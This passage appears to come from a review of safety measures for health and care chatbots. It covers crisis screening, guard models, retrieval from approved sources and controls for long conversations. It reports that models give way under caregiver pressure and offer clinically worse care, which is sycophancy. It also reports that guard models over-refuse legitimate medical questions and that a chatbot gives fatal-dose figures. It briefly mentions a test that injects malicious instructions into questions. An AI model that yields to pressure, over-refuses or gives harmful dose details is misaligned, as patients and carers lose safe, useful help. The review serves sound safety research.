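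All five models did worst when the danger was implicit. When someone asked what dose of a non-prescription medicine would be fatal, without saying why, Llama 4 Scout listed amounts for several common drugs. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models gave such answers even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. This supports a separate screening step, because a model doesn't reliably use that ability while composing an answer.

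Some of the safe replies were also of little use. GPT-4o-mini often answered suicidal messages with a stock apology, a statement that it couldn't help, and a suggestion to see a professional. About 27% of its replies to these messages scored in the middle of the scale. The scores are approximate. GPT-4o-mini's scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

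Chatbots also appear to respond inconsistently to crises in older people. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on cases of depression in old age and checked whether they gave a complete crisis response where one was needed. ChatGPT did so in 12 of 30 replies, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. The system had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

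The system underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Those responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the system reported that carbon dioxide was rising in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a further 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, it missed no emergencies. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but underestimate conditions that are dangerous because they are getting worse.

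Remarks from friends and relatives also affected the advice. In borderline cases, adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. Still, a family carer's message usually includes the carer's own view of how serious the symptoms are, so screening should assess the symptoms separately from that view.

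ChatGPT Health also has a crisis banner that links to the American suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 versions of cases involving suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only four. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal blood results. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, even though having thought of a method indicates greater risk.

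*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test resembled an exam. The instructions made the system pick a letter from A to D without first asking a question, and language models behave differently when they choose from a list than when they write freely. This is a good reason not to treat 52% as the miss rate in everyday use. This objection applies less to the banner findings, because the banner is a separate feature of the platform and doesn't depend on which letter the model picks. The results also describe the product as it was in January 2026.

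In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence in every one, so developers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to catch such errors.

### When blocking replaces help

A screen can reduce harm and still serve users less well. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a test made from 1,100 harmful medical queries, such as requests for help with covert poisoning or a deliberate overdose. About 40% are framed as professional requests, for instance as a question for a toxicology report. The paper compares these with 1,000 harmless questions from American medical licensing exams.

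Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model from Meta, caught 98.6% of the harmful queries and wrongly blocked 7.4% of the exam questions. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 46.0% and wrongly blocked 0.2%. One of the questions Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked was about which drugs relieve breathing distress in a dying patient, which a hospice nurse might well need to ask.

Li and colleagues then placed each guard in front of several language models and scored the replies that reached the user. Alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to only 1.6% of the harmful queries. It scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness because it usually declined the dangerous part and pointed the person somewhere appropriate. With Llama-Guard-3-1B in front, unsafe replies fell to 0.1%, but the helpfulness score dropped to 1.3. The guard prevented about 16 unsafe replies and replaced roughly a thousand good ones with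 a bare refusal. OpenAI's tool did worse in this pairing because it lowered helpfulness to 50.8 without reducing the unsafe share from 1.6%.

With a weaker model, few developers would object to losing some helpfulness in exchange for safer replies. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, gave unsafe replies to 61.8% of the harmful queries, and the same guard reduced this to 0.1%.

The low helpfulness scores also reflect the standard refusal used in the test, and a developer can write a better one. This matters most when a suicidal person asks about a fatal dose, since "I can't help with that" gives them nobody to call. A fixed message with a crisis number would be just as safe and much more useful. Another option is to let the model reply with guidance written for the specific type of crisis, as Areias and colleagues do when they confirm a risk.

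### Risks particular to older people

General guard models look for dangerous subjects, but for an older person the danger often comes from the circumstances. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Most younger adults could do this safely, but someone unsteady on their feet could have a serious fall. Fan and colleagues compiled 50 such risks, including scams, unsafe changes to medication and pressure over a will, from incident reports, earlier studies and 1,000 posts in an online eldercare forum.

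Existing guard models caught between 5.7% and 38.0% of the risky prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool was at the bottom of that range, and its results across four tests show how little one published figure says about the next use:

| Test of OpenAI's moderation tool | Dangerous messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crises (Nelson and colleagues) | 41.9% | 0.1% |
| Nvidia's suicide and self-harm messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 88.2% | 10.1% |
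| Harmful medical queries (Li and colleagues) | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Risks to older people (Fan and colleagues) | 5.7% | about 0.1% |

After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on their own data, it caught 96.3% of the risky prompts, up from 35.6%. They also gave an open guard model from OpenAI a written policy on the 50 risks, without retraining it, and its catch rate rose from 38.0% to 86.0%. A care provider can read and edit such a policy, for example to tighten the rules on money for a residential home or on falls for a worried family. Both results probably overstate performance in practice, because language models wrote most of the prompts and the fine-tuned guard was tested on the same kind of material it was trained on.

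Fan and colleagues found that, as in the crisis study, a model could recognise a danger and still reply unsafely. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95.2% of the risky prompts as unsafe when asked to classify them, but only 45.0% of its replies were safe. They therefore used the screen to advise the model instead of blocking the user. When the screen detects a risk, it adds a private note with a description of the danger and a request for a safer alternative. With these notes, the share of safe replies rose from 45.0% to 88.8% for Gemini and from 56.2% to 91.7% for GPT-5.1.

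The approach can undermine independence. The benchmark counts a prompt as unsafe if the user seems to be old and the request matches a listed risk without precautions, so it would flag a retired electrician of 75 who asks about the light. Fan and colleagues warn against assuming incapacity and recommend treating age as one cue among several. By their standard, a good reply also suggests a safer way to do the task, such as waiting for someone to hold the ladder. That fits dignity of risk much better than a refusal, though the electrician may still find the advice patronising.

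### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is easy to overlook because it produces no incident report. A carer who gets a useless reply just closes the app. Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation can also make people less willing to disclose information later.

Counting refusals of plainly harmless questions underestimates over-refusal, because few systems block a question about appointment times. Health-ORSC-Bench instead uses prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful. As Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, its developers rewrote toxic health requests into milder ones and kept a prompt only if at least four of seven guard models judged it not harmful. The prompts still resemble dangerous requests, so the share that a system blocks estimates its over-refusal.

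The weak point is that a prompt counts as harmless if most of seven guard models vote that it is. Up to three of them may have judged it harmful, so some of the blocks counted as errors may be reasonable. The vote could also discard the questions that guard models most often get wrong, such as the one about breathing distress in a dying patient, if most of the seven make the same mistake. A home-care company could avoid these problems by collecting a few hundred real questions from families and care workers and asking pharmacists and nurses to mark the ones that deserve an answer.

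## Making the model answer from approved knowledge

A message that passes screening can still get a wrong answer, because what a language model learned in training is often out of date. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes a request for an antibiotic against traveller's diarrhoea. American guidance for 2024 recommended azithromycin as an alternative to the group of drugs that includes ciprofloxacin, but one generated reply still suggested ciprofloxacin, partly because doctors in the training data had not always followed the guidance. Retraining would correct this only if enough of the new training text reflected the change in guidance.

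Retrieval makes updates quicker because it keeps the approved facts in a separate store called a knowledge base. When the guidance changes, someone replaces a document there without changing the model.

### From a document to an answer

Someone first has to choose the sources. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* covers chatbots for German patients with rheumatic diseases. Each chatbot could search only the latest valid national guideline for its disease. The home-care company would need the care plan, the medication-error procedure and a leaflet for each drug. Each document needs a date and a named person who withdraws it when it expires, because an old procedure reads as convincingly as the current one.

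The software then cuts the documents into passages. A long passage can bury the relevant line, while a short one can omit the context needed to understand it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) compared two ways of cutting up four European heart guidelines. One kept each table whole, and the other made a separate passage of each recommendation, together with its official strength and the quality of the evidence behind it. They used the passages to check claims that a model had written from memory. Separating the recommendations raised the number of genuine errors found from 63 to 72. Restricting the search to the right guideline and section raised it to 78, but this required knowing in advance which section each question came from.

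The two main ways to search are by keyword and by meaning. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It finds exact drug names well, but a search for "blood thinner" can miss a procedure that only uses the word "anticoagulant". A search by meaning, like the matching in NeMo Guardrails, uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers. The software compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *p* by the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is closer to 1 the more alike the texts are. This can match "blood thinner" to "anticoagulant", but it can also rank a passage on missed doses almost as high as one on double doses. The rheumatology chatbots combine both searches and then re-rank the results.

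Neither kind accounts for a source's authority. *ClinicBot* (2026) argues that ranking by similarity fails in medicine for this reason, and that systems should organise evidence by grade.

Finally, the software gives the model the question and the best passages, often between two and 16. It instructs the model to answer only from those passages and to include a citation that the reader can open. But models don't always follow instructions, so the model may still fill a gap with information from its training.

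### Drug databases, knowledge graphs and care plans

Guidelines are mostly free text, which suits explanations, but a structured source is safer for exact facts. A drug database has one entry per drug, with separate fields for doses and interactions, and the software looks up the entry by name or code. If there is no entry, the lookup finds nothing, whereas a search by similarity always has a closest match, however poor. Ordinary software can also do the arithmetic. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that calculates each patient's dose from a formulary, a list of approved drugs and doses.

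A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as "warfarin interacts with aspirin". Software can follow several links to answer a question that no single passage covers. The system in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* combines a graph built from pneumonia guidelines with similar past cases, rules written by clinicians, and seven measurements of the patient's liver and kidney function. A clinician then reviews the recommended drug and dose.

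A care plan describes one person, so the software should select it by that person's identity number. Two residents' plans can have almost the same wording, and a search by meaning could return the wrong one. Most care systems need free text as well as structured fields, because some important details don't fit into fields, for example that a woman accepts help with washing only from someone she knows.

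Structuring guidelines takes a lot of work. Masimov and colleagues produced 627 records and encoded every table and figure by hand to cover selected sections of just four guidelines.

### How far retrieval reduces errors

*Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of a system, also called Almanac, that searched selected medical websites. Doctors compared its answers to 130 clinical questions with ChatGPT's. Almanac scored 18 percentage points higher on factuality on average. In cardiology, it scored 91% and ChatGPT scored 69%. Its gain in completeness was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors still preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, which Zakka and colleagues attributed to training that made ChatGPT sound more human.

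Both of those models are long out of date. A recent evaluation at Oxford's hospitals found a much larger gain. The right antibiotic depends on which bacteria are common locally and which drugs they resist, so general medical knowledge isn't enough. Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026), in *An antibiotic chatbot*, gave the hospitals' own guidelines to gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on site. It answered 186 of 200 simulated questions, and a second language model rated 87% of the answers fully correct, 8% partially correct and 5% incorrect. Without the guidelines, the same model got 11% fully correct, and the far more capable GPT-5.4 got 46%. Infection specialists reviewed answers to 57 questions written by people, and rated 81% fully correct and 18% partially correct.

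Much of this gap reflects whether a model has information about Oxford's local rules, which neither model had much chance to learn in training. A jump from 11% to 87% is therefore unlikely on ordinary medical questions.

*Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 45 health professionals at one site. The group using Ask Eolas, a language model with retrieval, made no prescribing errors, while the group with a guideline app made six and the group with PDF guidelines made eight. This suggests that the tool is a better way to look things up than the app or the PDFs. The study can't show how much retrieval adds to a language model, because no group used a model without it.

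### When retrieval makes answers worse

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined every stage of the process for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. Retrieval drew on a broad knowledge base of research papers, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks. The software gave the models 16 passages per question, and the experts judged only 22% of them relevant.

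With retrieval, the share of answers without factual errors fell by six points from 68% for GPT-4o and by one point from 39.5% for Llama. Both models also left out slightly more of the essential information.

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. They trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first answer as a new search query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions to 12 points above its score without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on two difficult sets, but did not improve on three others where it already scored well.

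*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) also found that retrieval did badly on everyday health questions. The knowledge base came from a medical school's curriculum, and seven doctors and medical students compared pairs of answers without knowing which one used it. They preferred the answer without retrieval in 136 of 140 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had no clear preference between the paired answers from the two ChatGPT models. Almanac showed that preference isn't the same as accuracy, but a margin this wide is hard to dismiss. Medical textbooks may be the wrong source for answering questions from the public.

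Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. Still, the results fit a pattern in which retrieval helps most when the answer is in a narrow source that the model could not have learned, such as Oxford's guidelines or the mother's care plan. On a general question, such as whether blood thinners cause bruising, retrieving loosely related passages may do more harm than good. The home-care company should test its assistant with and without retrieval on both kinds of question.

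### Declining when nothing suitable turns up

Kim and colleagues' software always gave the model 16 passages, however poor the match. Almanac instead instructed the model to reply that it had insufficient information if no passage reached a similarity of 0.83. This cut-off also gave some protection against manipulation. When Zakka and colleagues added malicious instructions to 25 of the questions, they resembled the stored articles less, so the score fell below 0.83 and Almanac usually gave no answer. Almanac scored 95% on this test, compared with 0% for ChatGPT.

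A similarity score measures whether a passage is on the same subject, not whether it answers the question. A leaflet on what to do after a missed dose of blood thinner may score highly for the daughter's message about a double dose. The Oxford chatbot recognised only five of nine questions that its guidelines didn't cover. Nine questions is a small sample, but the failure is serious because the user may mistake an answer from the model's memory for hospital policy.

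Raising the cut-off makes the system decline more questions that it could have answered. The 0.83 figure is also specific to one embedding model, so a developer who changes the model has to set the cut-off again.

For high-risk subjects, a developer can require particular facts instead of a score. Before the assistant says anything about the mother's tablets, the code could check that the care plan has a current entry for that drug. If it doesn't, the assistant should tell the daughter what is missing and give her the pharmacist's number.

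### HIVBot-SGC

*SafeGenChat* (Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) presents HIVBot-SGC, a chatbot that separates low-risk questions from higher-risk medical ones. Low-risk questions take a fast path, where the language model Llama-3-8B writes an answer using retrieval. Higher-risk questions take a traceable path, where fixed rules return one of 47 verified answers from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. The chatbot also has a do-not-answer list for questions that are unsafe, out of scope or potentially harmful.

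The software chooses a path in five steps:

1. It assigns a risk level by matching words in the message against a list. "Medication" means high risk and "die" means unacceptable risk, while most other messages count as limited risk.
2. If the risk exceeds 0.8, the message goes straight to the traceable path.
3. Until the traceable path has handled 15 questions, it takes all the others too.
4. After that, the software combines the risk with the model's confidence and its record, meaning how closely its past answers matched verified ones. The fast path stays open only if the combined score exceeds 0.5.
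5. If a verified answer exists for comparison, the model's answer must reach a similarity of 0.6. Otherwise the traceable path takes over.

In the last step, the software treats the model's answer as correct if no verified answer exists, so the answer goes unchecked when the user most needs a check. Similarity is also a weak test of correctness, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can score as nearly identical. Like any keyword screen, the word list can miss relevant messages such as "I've run out of my pills", which doesn't contain "medication".

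The fast path retrieves the two stored questions closest to the user's, which can leave an answer without the context it needs. One UNAIDS answer tells readers to follow "the advice given in question 11" with one exception, and is of little use unless the system also retrieves question 11.

Aydin and colleagues also considered replacing the word list with a guard model, IBM's Granite Guardian. It classified 43 of the 47 trusted entries as harmless. The four it did not included a question about whether two people who both have HIV can safely have unprotected sex with each other, which is the kind of question such a service exists to answer. The team has not yet evaluated the chatbot with users, so nobody knows how often it picks the wrong path.

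### The care-home smart speaker

Dehghani, Kureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Multi-Agent Voice-Enabled Smart Speaker for Care Homes*, tested a device that lets care workers dictate notes, ask about residents and set reminders while their hands are busy. It turns speech into text, and a language model identifies the resident, the type of care and any reminder. The device stores notes in a database, adds reminders to a calendar, and retrieves notes when staff ask for them. The evaluation used 330 transcripts from supervised trials in two English care homes and from controlled tests, and included no real residents' data.

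The speech figures below come from an earlier paper on the same device, Carrick, Dethlefs and colleagues (2025), *Speech-Controlled Smart Speaker for Accurate, Real-Time Health and Care Record Management*. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Stage | Errors |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition, recorded British and Irish accents | 1.0% of words, down from 16.8% before tuning |
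| Speech recognition, live in an office | 6.6% of words, against 15.4% for the untuned model |
| Identifying the resident and type of care | None in 330 with GPT-5.2; about 2% with Llama 3; about a third with Qwen |
| Noticing a reminder | GPT-5.2 missed none of 184 but reported 36 that didn't exist; Llama 3 missed 53 and Qwen 77, with no false reports |
| Creating the right number of calendar entries | Wrong in about 15% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 44% with the other two |
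| Retrieving notes | Five test questions and no error rate |

The perfect score for identifying residents is less impressive because the test had only three residents for each type of care. A real home may have dozens, some with similar names. The calendar figure covers only the number of entries, so a reminder set for the wrong time could still count as correct. GPT-5.2's false reminders are a nuisance, but a missed reminder could lead to a missed dose of medicine. Dehghani and colleagues recommend that staff confirm uncertain reminders before the device schedules them.

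Speech recognition can also invent text. When Carrick and colleagues paused for three seconds after each sentence, the software, running without a check for background noise, filled the silences with gibberish. The error rate reached 185.5%, exceeding 100% because added words count as errors. In another test, the recording stopped at "Hopefully, s-", and the software completed it as "Hopefully, something will work out", when the speaker had actually said "Hopefully, sentences won't be missed out". To prevent such errors, the device ignores sound that is too close to the background level and saves a phrase only once it is complete.

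The live test had one speaker, and neither paper reports a word error rate for speech in a care home. The tuning data also did not include the accents of care workers from Eastern Europe, Nigeria and South Asia, whom Carrick and colleagues describe as an important part of the British workforce.

There is even less evidence on retrieval. With GPT-5.2, keyword search gave the answers closest to the correct ones on one measure, but the researchers found the combined search's results more relevant when they read them. If the match is weak, the device should ask a question or reply "insufficient evidence".

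### How a sourced answer still goes wrong

The search may miss the right passage. For 31% of Kim and colleagues' questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved was relevant. The figure was 37% for the exam-style questions, which were full of medical history, and 25% for the patients' own questions. A daughter who describes her mother's whole week may mention the double dose in half a sentence, so it helps to reduce the message to its central question before searching.

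Sources can also be out of date or disagree. Masimov and colleagues audited 606 claims that their checking model had flagged as contradicting the heart guidelines. Of these, 37 followed a different version of a guideline and 50 were correct according to another source. In home care, the plan might list warfarin while a newer hospital letter lists a different blood thinner. Relying on the newest document would often work, but not if the letter contains a mistake. It is safer to show both entries and send the question to a pharmacist.

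A model given the right passage may still depart from it in its answer. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages per question and only 1.8 relevant ones. Of the statements with irrelevant citations, 95.2% were true, so the model probably knew them already and the citation added nothing. The false ones are dangerous because a citation makes them more convincing. Llama took 38% of its references from outside the retrieved passages, and Kim and colleagues could not trace 77% of those. A later check can compare the finished answer with its source.

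A correct guideline may not fit the patient. The Oxford chatbot did worse on complex cases, such as patients with poor kidney function. Among the 59 distinct errors that Masimov and colleagues confirmed, six applied a correct statement to too broad or too narrow a group of patients. Retrieving a guideline also can't supply a missing fact about the patient. When Zakka and colleagues removed key words from five case descriptions, both Almanac and ChatGPT scored zero. The system has to ask for the missing fact or take it from the patient's record, as the pneumonia system does with kidney results.

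A voice assistant may transcribe a question incorrectly. If it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", or mistakes one resident's name for another's, a search that works correctly can still return a genuine passage about the wrong dose or the wrong person. In early tests with care workers, Dehghani and colleagues saw transcription errors and ambiguous phrasing lead to wrong or missing results even though each component worked as intended. At the live error rate of 6.6%, about half of ten-word questions would contain at least one wrong word if errors were independent. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a question about medication often depends on one name and one number, so the device should read both back before it searches.

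## Keeping a long conversation within bounds

An assistant can answer every message acceptably and still end up giving bad advice. Suppose the daughter whose mother took a double dose of blood thinner gets the pharmacist's number and keeps writing. She writes that the line is busy, and the assistant sympathises. She says her mother looks fine, and it agrees that this is a good sign. She asks whether people usually cope with one extra tablet, and it answers that many do. When she writes, "So we'll carry on as normal tonight," it wishes them both a restful evening. A reviewer who saw these replies one at a time might pass them all, but together they amount to telling her that she needn't call the pharmacist.

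Researchers call this gradual slide drift, and it happens even when the user has no particular goal. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) had three volunteers hold 150 conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, under a standing instruction to make small talk. Two assistants rated every message on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written it. With each message, the models' replies became about 0.1 points wordier and 0.1 points less coherent, or about a point over ten messages. The replies also became more informative and did less to draw the other person out. One volunteer complained that the chatbot was "exacerbating any positive or negative sentiments I conveyed", which could harm someone who is frightened or lonely.

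### Caregivers who press for the wrong care

Those models are very old, but newer ones drift too, and they drift much more when the user wants a particular answer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and reference works, split equally between older adults, children and animals. A language model plays the caregiver, and the model under test is told to act as a doctor or vet, with no guardrails.

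In one version of each case, the caregiver asks ordinary follow-up questions, and in another keeps asking for a specific, clinically worse option while the facts about the patient stay the same. A judge model read the replies in order and stopped at the first one that offered inappropriate care, or after five replies. The table includes only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate. The first number in each cell is for ordinary follow-up and the second is for pressure.

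| Model | Older adults: % that went wrong | Children: % that went wrong | Animals: % that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.9 → 11.1 | 9.8 → 21.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1 → 32.9 | 7.0 → 37.3 | 2.7 → 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.7 → 35.1 | 5.1 → 33.1 | 2.8 → 29.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.2 → 37.4 | 33.3 → 40.8 | 19.0 → 34.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.9 → 46.5 | 19.7 → 35.4 | 10.7 → 51.4 |
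| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7 → 67.9 | 26.2 → 64.8 | 16.1 → 77.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.2 → 77.0 | 36.4 → 74.7 | 36.8 → 72.8 |

A test of single replies would have missed most of these failures. On a subset of the cases about older adults, averaged over all seven models, 5.5% of the conversations under pressure had gone wrong by the first reply, 25.5% by the second, 34.7% by the third, 41.2% by the fourth and 44.7% by the fifth.

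In one of the conversations, a parent asked for acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy four-month-old who spat up after feeds. Canadian guidance advises against the medicine for such babies, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined and explained why. The parent replied that medicine was still the only manageable option but mentioned no new symptoms. The model gave way in its second reply, which set out a two-week trial with criteria for stopping, repeated the risks, and offered to write the prescription. A check for missing warnings would have passed this reply because its warnings were sensible.

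Mishra and colleagues tried five kinds of pressure, and an appeal to what is manageable was the most effective. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate across the three settings from 33.9% to 65.2%. Home-care companies should expect this appeal often, because families and care workers are short of time and money. Several models also did especially badly on questions about support, rehabilitation and safety, which make up much of social care.

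The gap between the two numbers in each cell is probably too wide, because the judge model seems to have missed failures in ordinary follow-up. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 conversations with pressure and 30 with ordinary follow-up. In the conversations with pressure, one trainee found 14 failures and the other 13, compared with the judge's 14. But each trainee also found eight failures among the ordinary conversations, all of which the judge had passed. The simulated caregivers were told to persist, so the figures don't show how often real families get bad advice.

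The models gave way about as often when an older person asked for a worse option as when that person's adult child did. Giving way to the child is more serious, because the right to make an unwise choice belongs to the person receiving care. Mishra and colleagues checked replies to caregivers who pressed for the worse option. Only 14.1% of those replies contained a question about the patient's own wishes or a recommendation to find them out.

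In the cases about children, adding a paragraph to the instructions that told the model to put the patient's care first cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate under pressure from 64.8% to 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 37.3% to 34.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### From fixed scripts to free conversation

If instructions can't keep a conversation within bounds, ordinary software has to do it. The designs differ in how much control they leave to the model.

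| Design | What the model does | What the software guarantees | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue | Interprets the user's message | Every sentence on the screen is one that a person approved | Any answer that nobody wrote in advance |
| State machine | Interprets the message and words each step | The steps come in a permitted order | The freedom to change the subject or skip a step |
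| Free conversation with a supervising program | Writes every reply | A check runs before each reply appears | Little, apart from delays and some wrongly blocked replies |

In a scripted dialogue, the model picks a label from a fixed list, such as "double dose" or "none of these", and ordinary code displays the prewritten reply for that label. The system cannot invent a dose because it shows only these replies. It can still choose the wrong one, and its replies can seem to ignore what the user has written, as Tessa's original scripts sometimes did.

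A state machine is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. For the double-dose message it could look like this:

```
DOUBLE DOSE REPORTED
        |
        v
DANGER SIGNS? ------ yes or unclear ----> EMERGENCY NUMBER
        |                                       ^
        no                                      |
        v                                       |
RING PHARMACIST ---- new danger sign -----------+
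        |                                       |
        v                                       |
GOT THROUGH? ------- new danger sign -----------+
    |       |
   yes      no
    |       |
    v       v
  CLOSE   HAND OVER TO ON-CALL STAFF
```

A clinician would decide which danger signs to ask about, such as bleeding, a blow to the head or collapse. No arrow leads to a stage where the assistant advises on tonight's tablet, which anyone can confirm by following the arrows. If the daughter writes "just tell me yes or no", her message matches no arrow, so the conversation stays at the same stage and the assistant gives her the pharmacist's number again.

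The guarantee covers the order of the stages but not the wording. At the pharmacist stage, the model could still write "do ring them, though I'm sure she'll be fine". The company can prevent this with fixed text at the stages that matter most, or with a check on each draft.

The model also has to interpret the answers. "She's a bit muddled, but she's always like that" could count as yes, no or unclear. This diagram treats unclear answers as danger signs, which will send some families to the emergency services unnecessarily. The diagram has no place for unexpected but important information. If the daughter mentions that her mother has just started an antibiotic, which can strengthen the effect of some blood thinners, the software should at least add this to the details for the pharmacist.

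### Rules that last beyond one reply

A developer who wants a freer conversation can leave its course open and set only a few rules that apply throughout. Once the daughter has reported a double dose, for example, no later reply may tell her whether to give the next tablet. Logicians write this rule as G(*d* → G ¬*a*), where G means "at every point from now on", *d* means that the user has reported a double dose, and *a* means that a reply advises on the next tablet.

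Other rules have an end point or a deadline. For example, the ban on advice could last until a clinician's instruction is in the record. After someone discloses abuse, the model might have to provide a contact outside the household within two replies.

To apply these rules, the software needs a memory outside the model. When it detects a double dose, it sets a marker in its own records and checks every later draft against the rules that the marker switches on. An instruction in the prompt can lose influence as the conversation grows, but the marker stays in place.

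The comparison is exact, but it usually relies on a classifier to detect the double dose and the advice, and the classifier can be wrong. A missed disclosure is worse here than in a check on single replies, because the rule then doesn't apply until the user mentions the double dose again.

Someone also has to decide when a rule expires. Ash's closer monitoring, for instance, ends after at most five turns, so it would no longer be active if a person disclosed a plan and then talked about work for six turns. But if a rule that shows a crisis number never expired, someone who mentioned an old suicide attempt once would see the number under every later reply. The same decision applies to the crisis guidance that Areias and colleagues give their model.

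When caregivers press the assistant to change its advice, it might also help to have the software record the first recommendation. The software could then hold back any reply that changes it, unless the user has reported a new fact about the patient. In the case of the baby, this rule would have stopped the second reply. It would also preserve a wrong first answer, so a person should review cases where the user keeps objecting. Mishra and colleagues tested only the added instructions, so nobody knows how well the rule would work on their cases.

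### The Grounded Observer

The most fully described design for supervising free conversation is the Grounded Observer, which Ramnauth and colleagues presented in their 2026 paper on guardrails inspired by robotics. Robot engineers keep a mechanical arm off a hot stove by adding a separate program that intercepts each movement and blocks the unsafe ones, rather than relying on a learned controller to avoid the stove.

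Ramnauth and colleagues apply this to conversation by describing it as a series of states. The state *s*ₜ contains everything relevant up to turn *t*, such as the messages so far and the user's apparent mood. The system takes an action *a*ₜ, usually a reply, and the conversation moves to a new state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ)

Here *ξ*ₜ stands for whatever the system doesn't control, mainly what the user does next. The designer defines a set of acceptable states, *S*_safe. A reply is admissible only if it leads to an acceptable state whatever happens next:

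*A*_safe(*s*ₜ) = { *a* : *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*, *ξ*) ∈ *S*_safe for every possible *ξ* }

If the conversation starts in an acceptable state and the system sends only admissible replies, every later state is acceptable too. This guarantee depends on knowing how the conversation changes after each reply (*f*) and which states are acceptable (*S*_safe). But nobody can list everything a frightened person might write next, and no program can determine with certainty that a conversation has become falsely reassuring.

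The Grounded Observer therefore works with estimates. A base model drafts a reply, and the design assumes nothing about how well that model behaves. Other programs score the draft and the conversation so far on measures such as length, tone or the user's frustration. Each constraint, which Ramnauth and colleagues call an overlay, sets a limit on one or more scores. The observer compares the scores with the limits before the user sees the reply. Because the constraints are separate from the model, a care provider can tighten one without retraining the model.

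In a worked example, a constraint requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the user seems frustrated. A draft that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. The designer sets a tolerance for each constraint, so this draft passes if the tolerance is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.01. A constraint on style can have a large tolerance, but a ban on dose advice should have almost none.

When a draft breaks a constraint, the observer has several options:

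- It can filter, which means holding the draft back.
- It can make the base model regenerate the reply, with a note on what was wrong. The designer limits the number of attempts, after which the system can send a reply written in advance.
- It can redirect the conversation by giving the base model new guidance for later turns. After a minor fault, it may let the current reply through and correct only what follows.

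Ramnauth and colleagues also propose an extension that checks how a conversation might continue after a draft reply. If a user writes, "I don't think anyone would care if I disappeared", and the draft gently suggests getting some rest, a check on that reply alone might pass it because it contains nothing harmful. With the extension, a second model would simulate what the user might write next, and the observer would reject the draft if many of the simulated conversations ended in a crisis.

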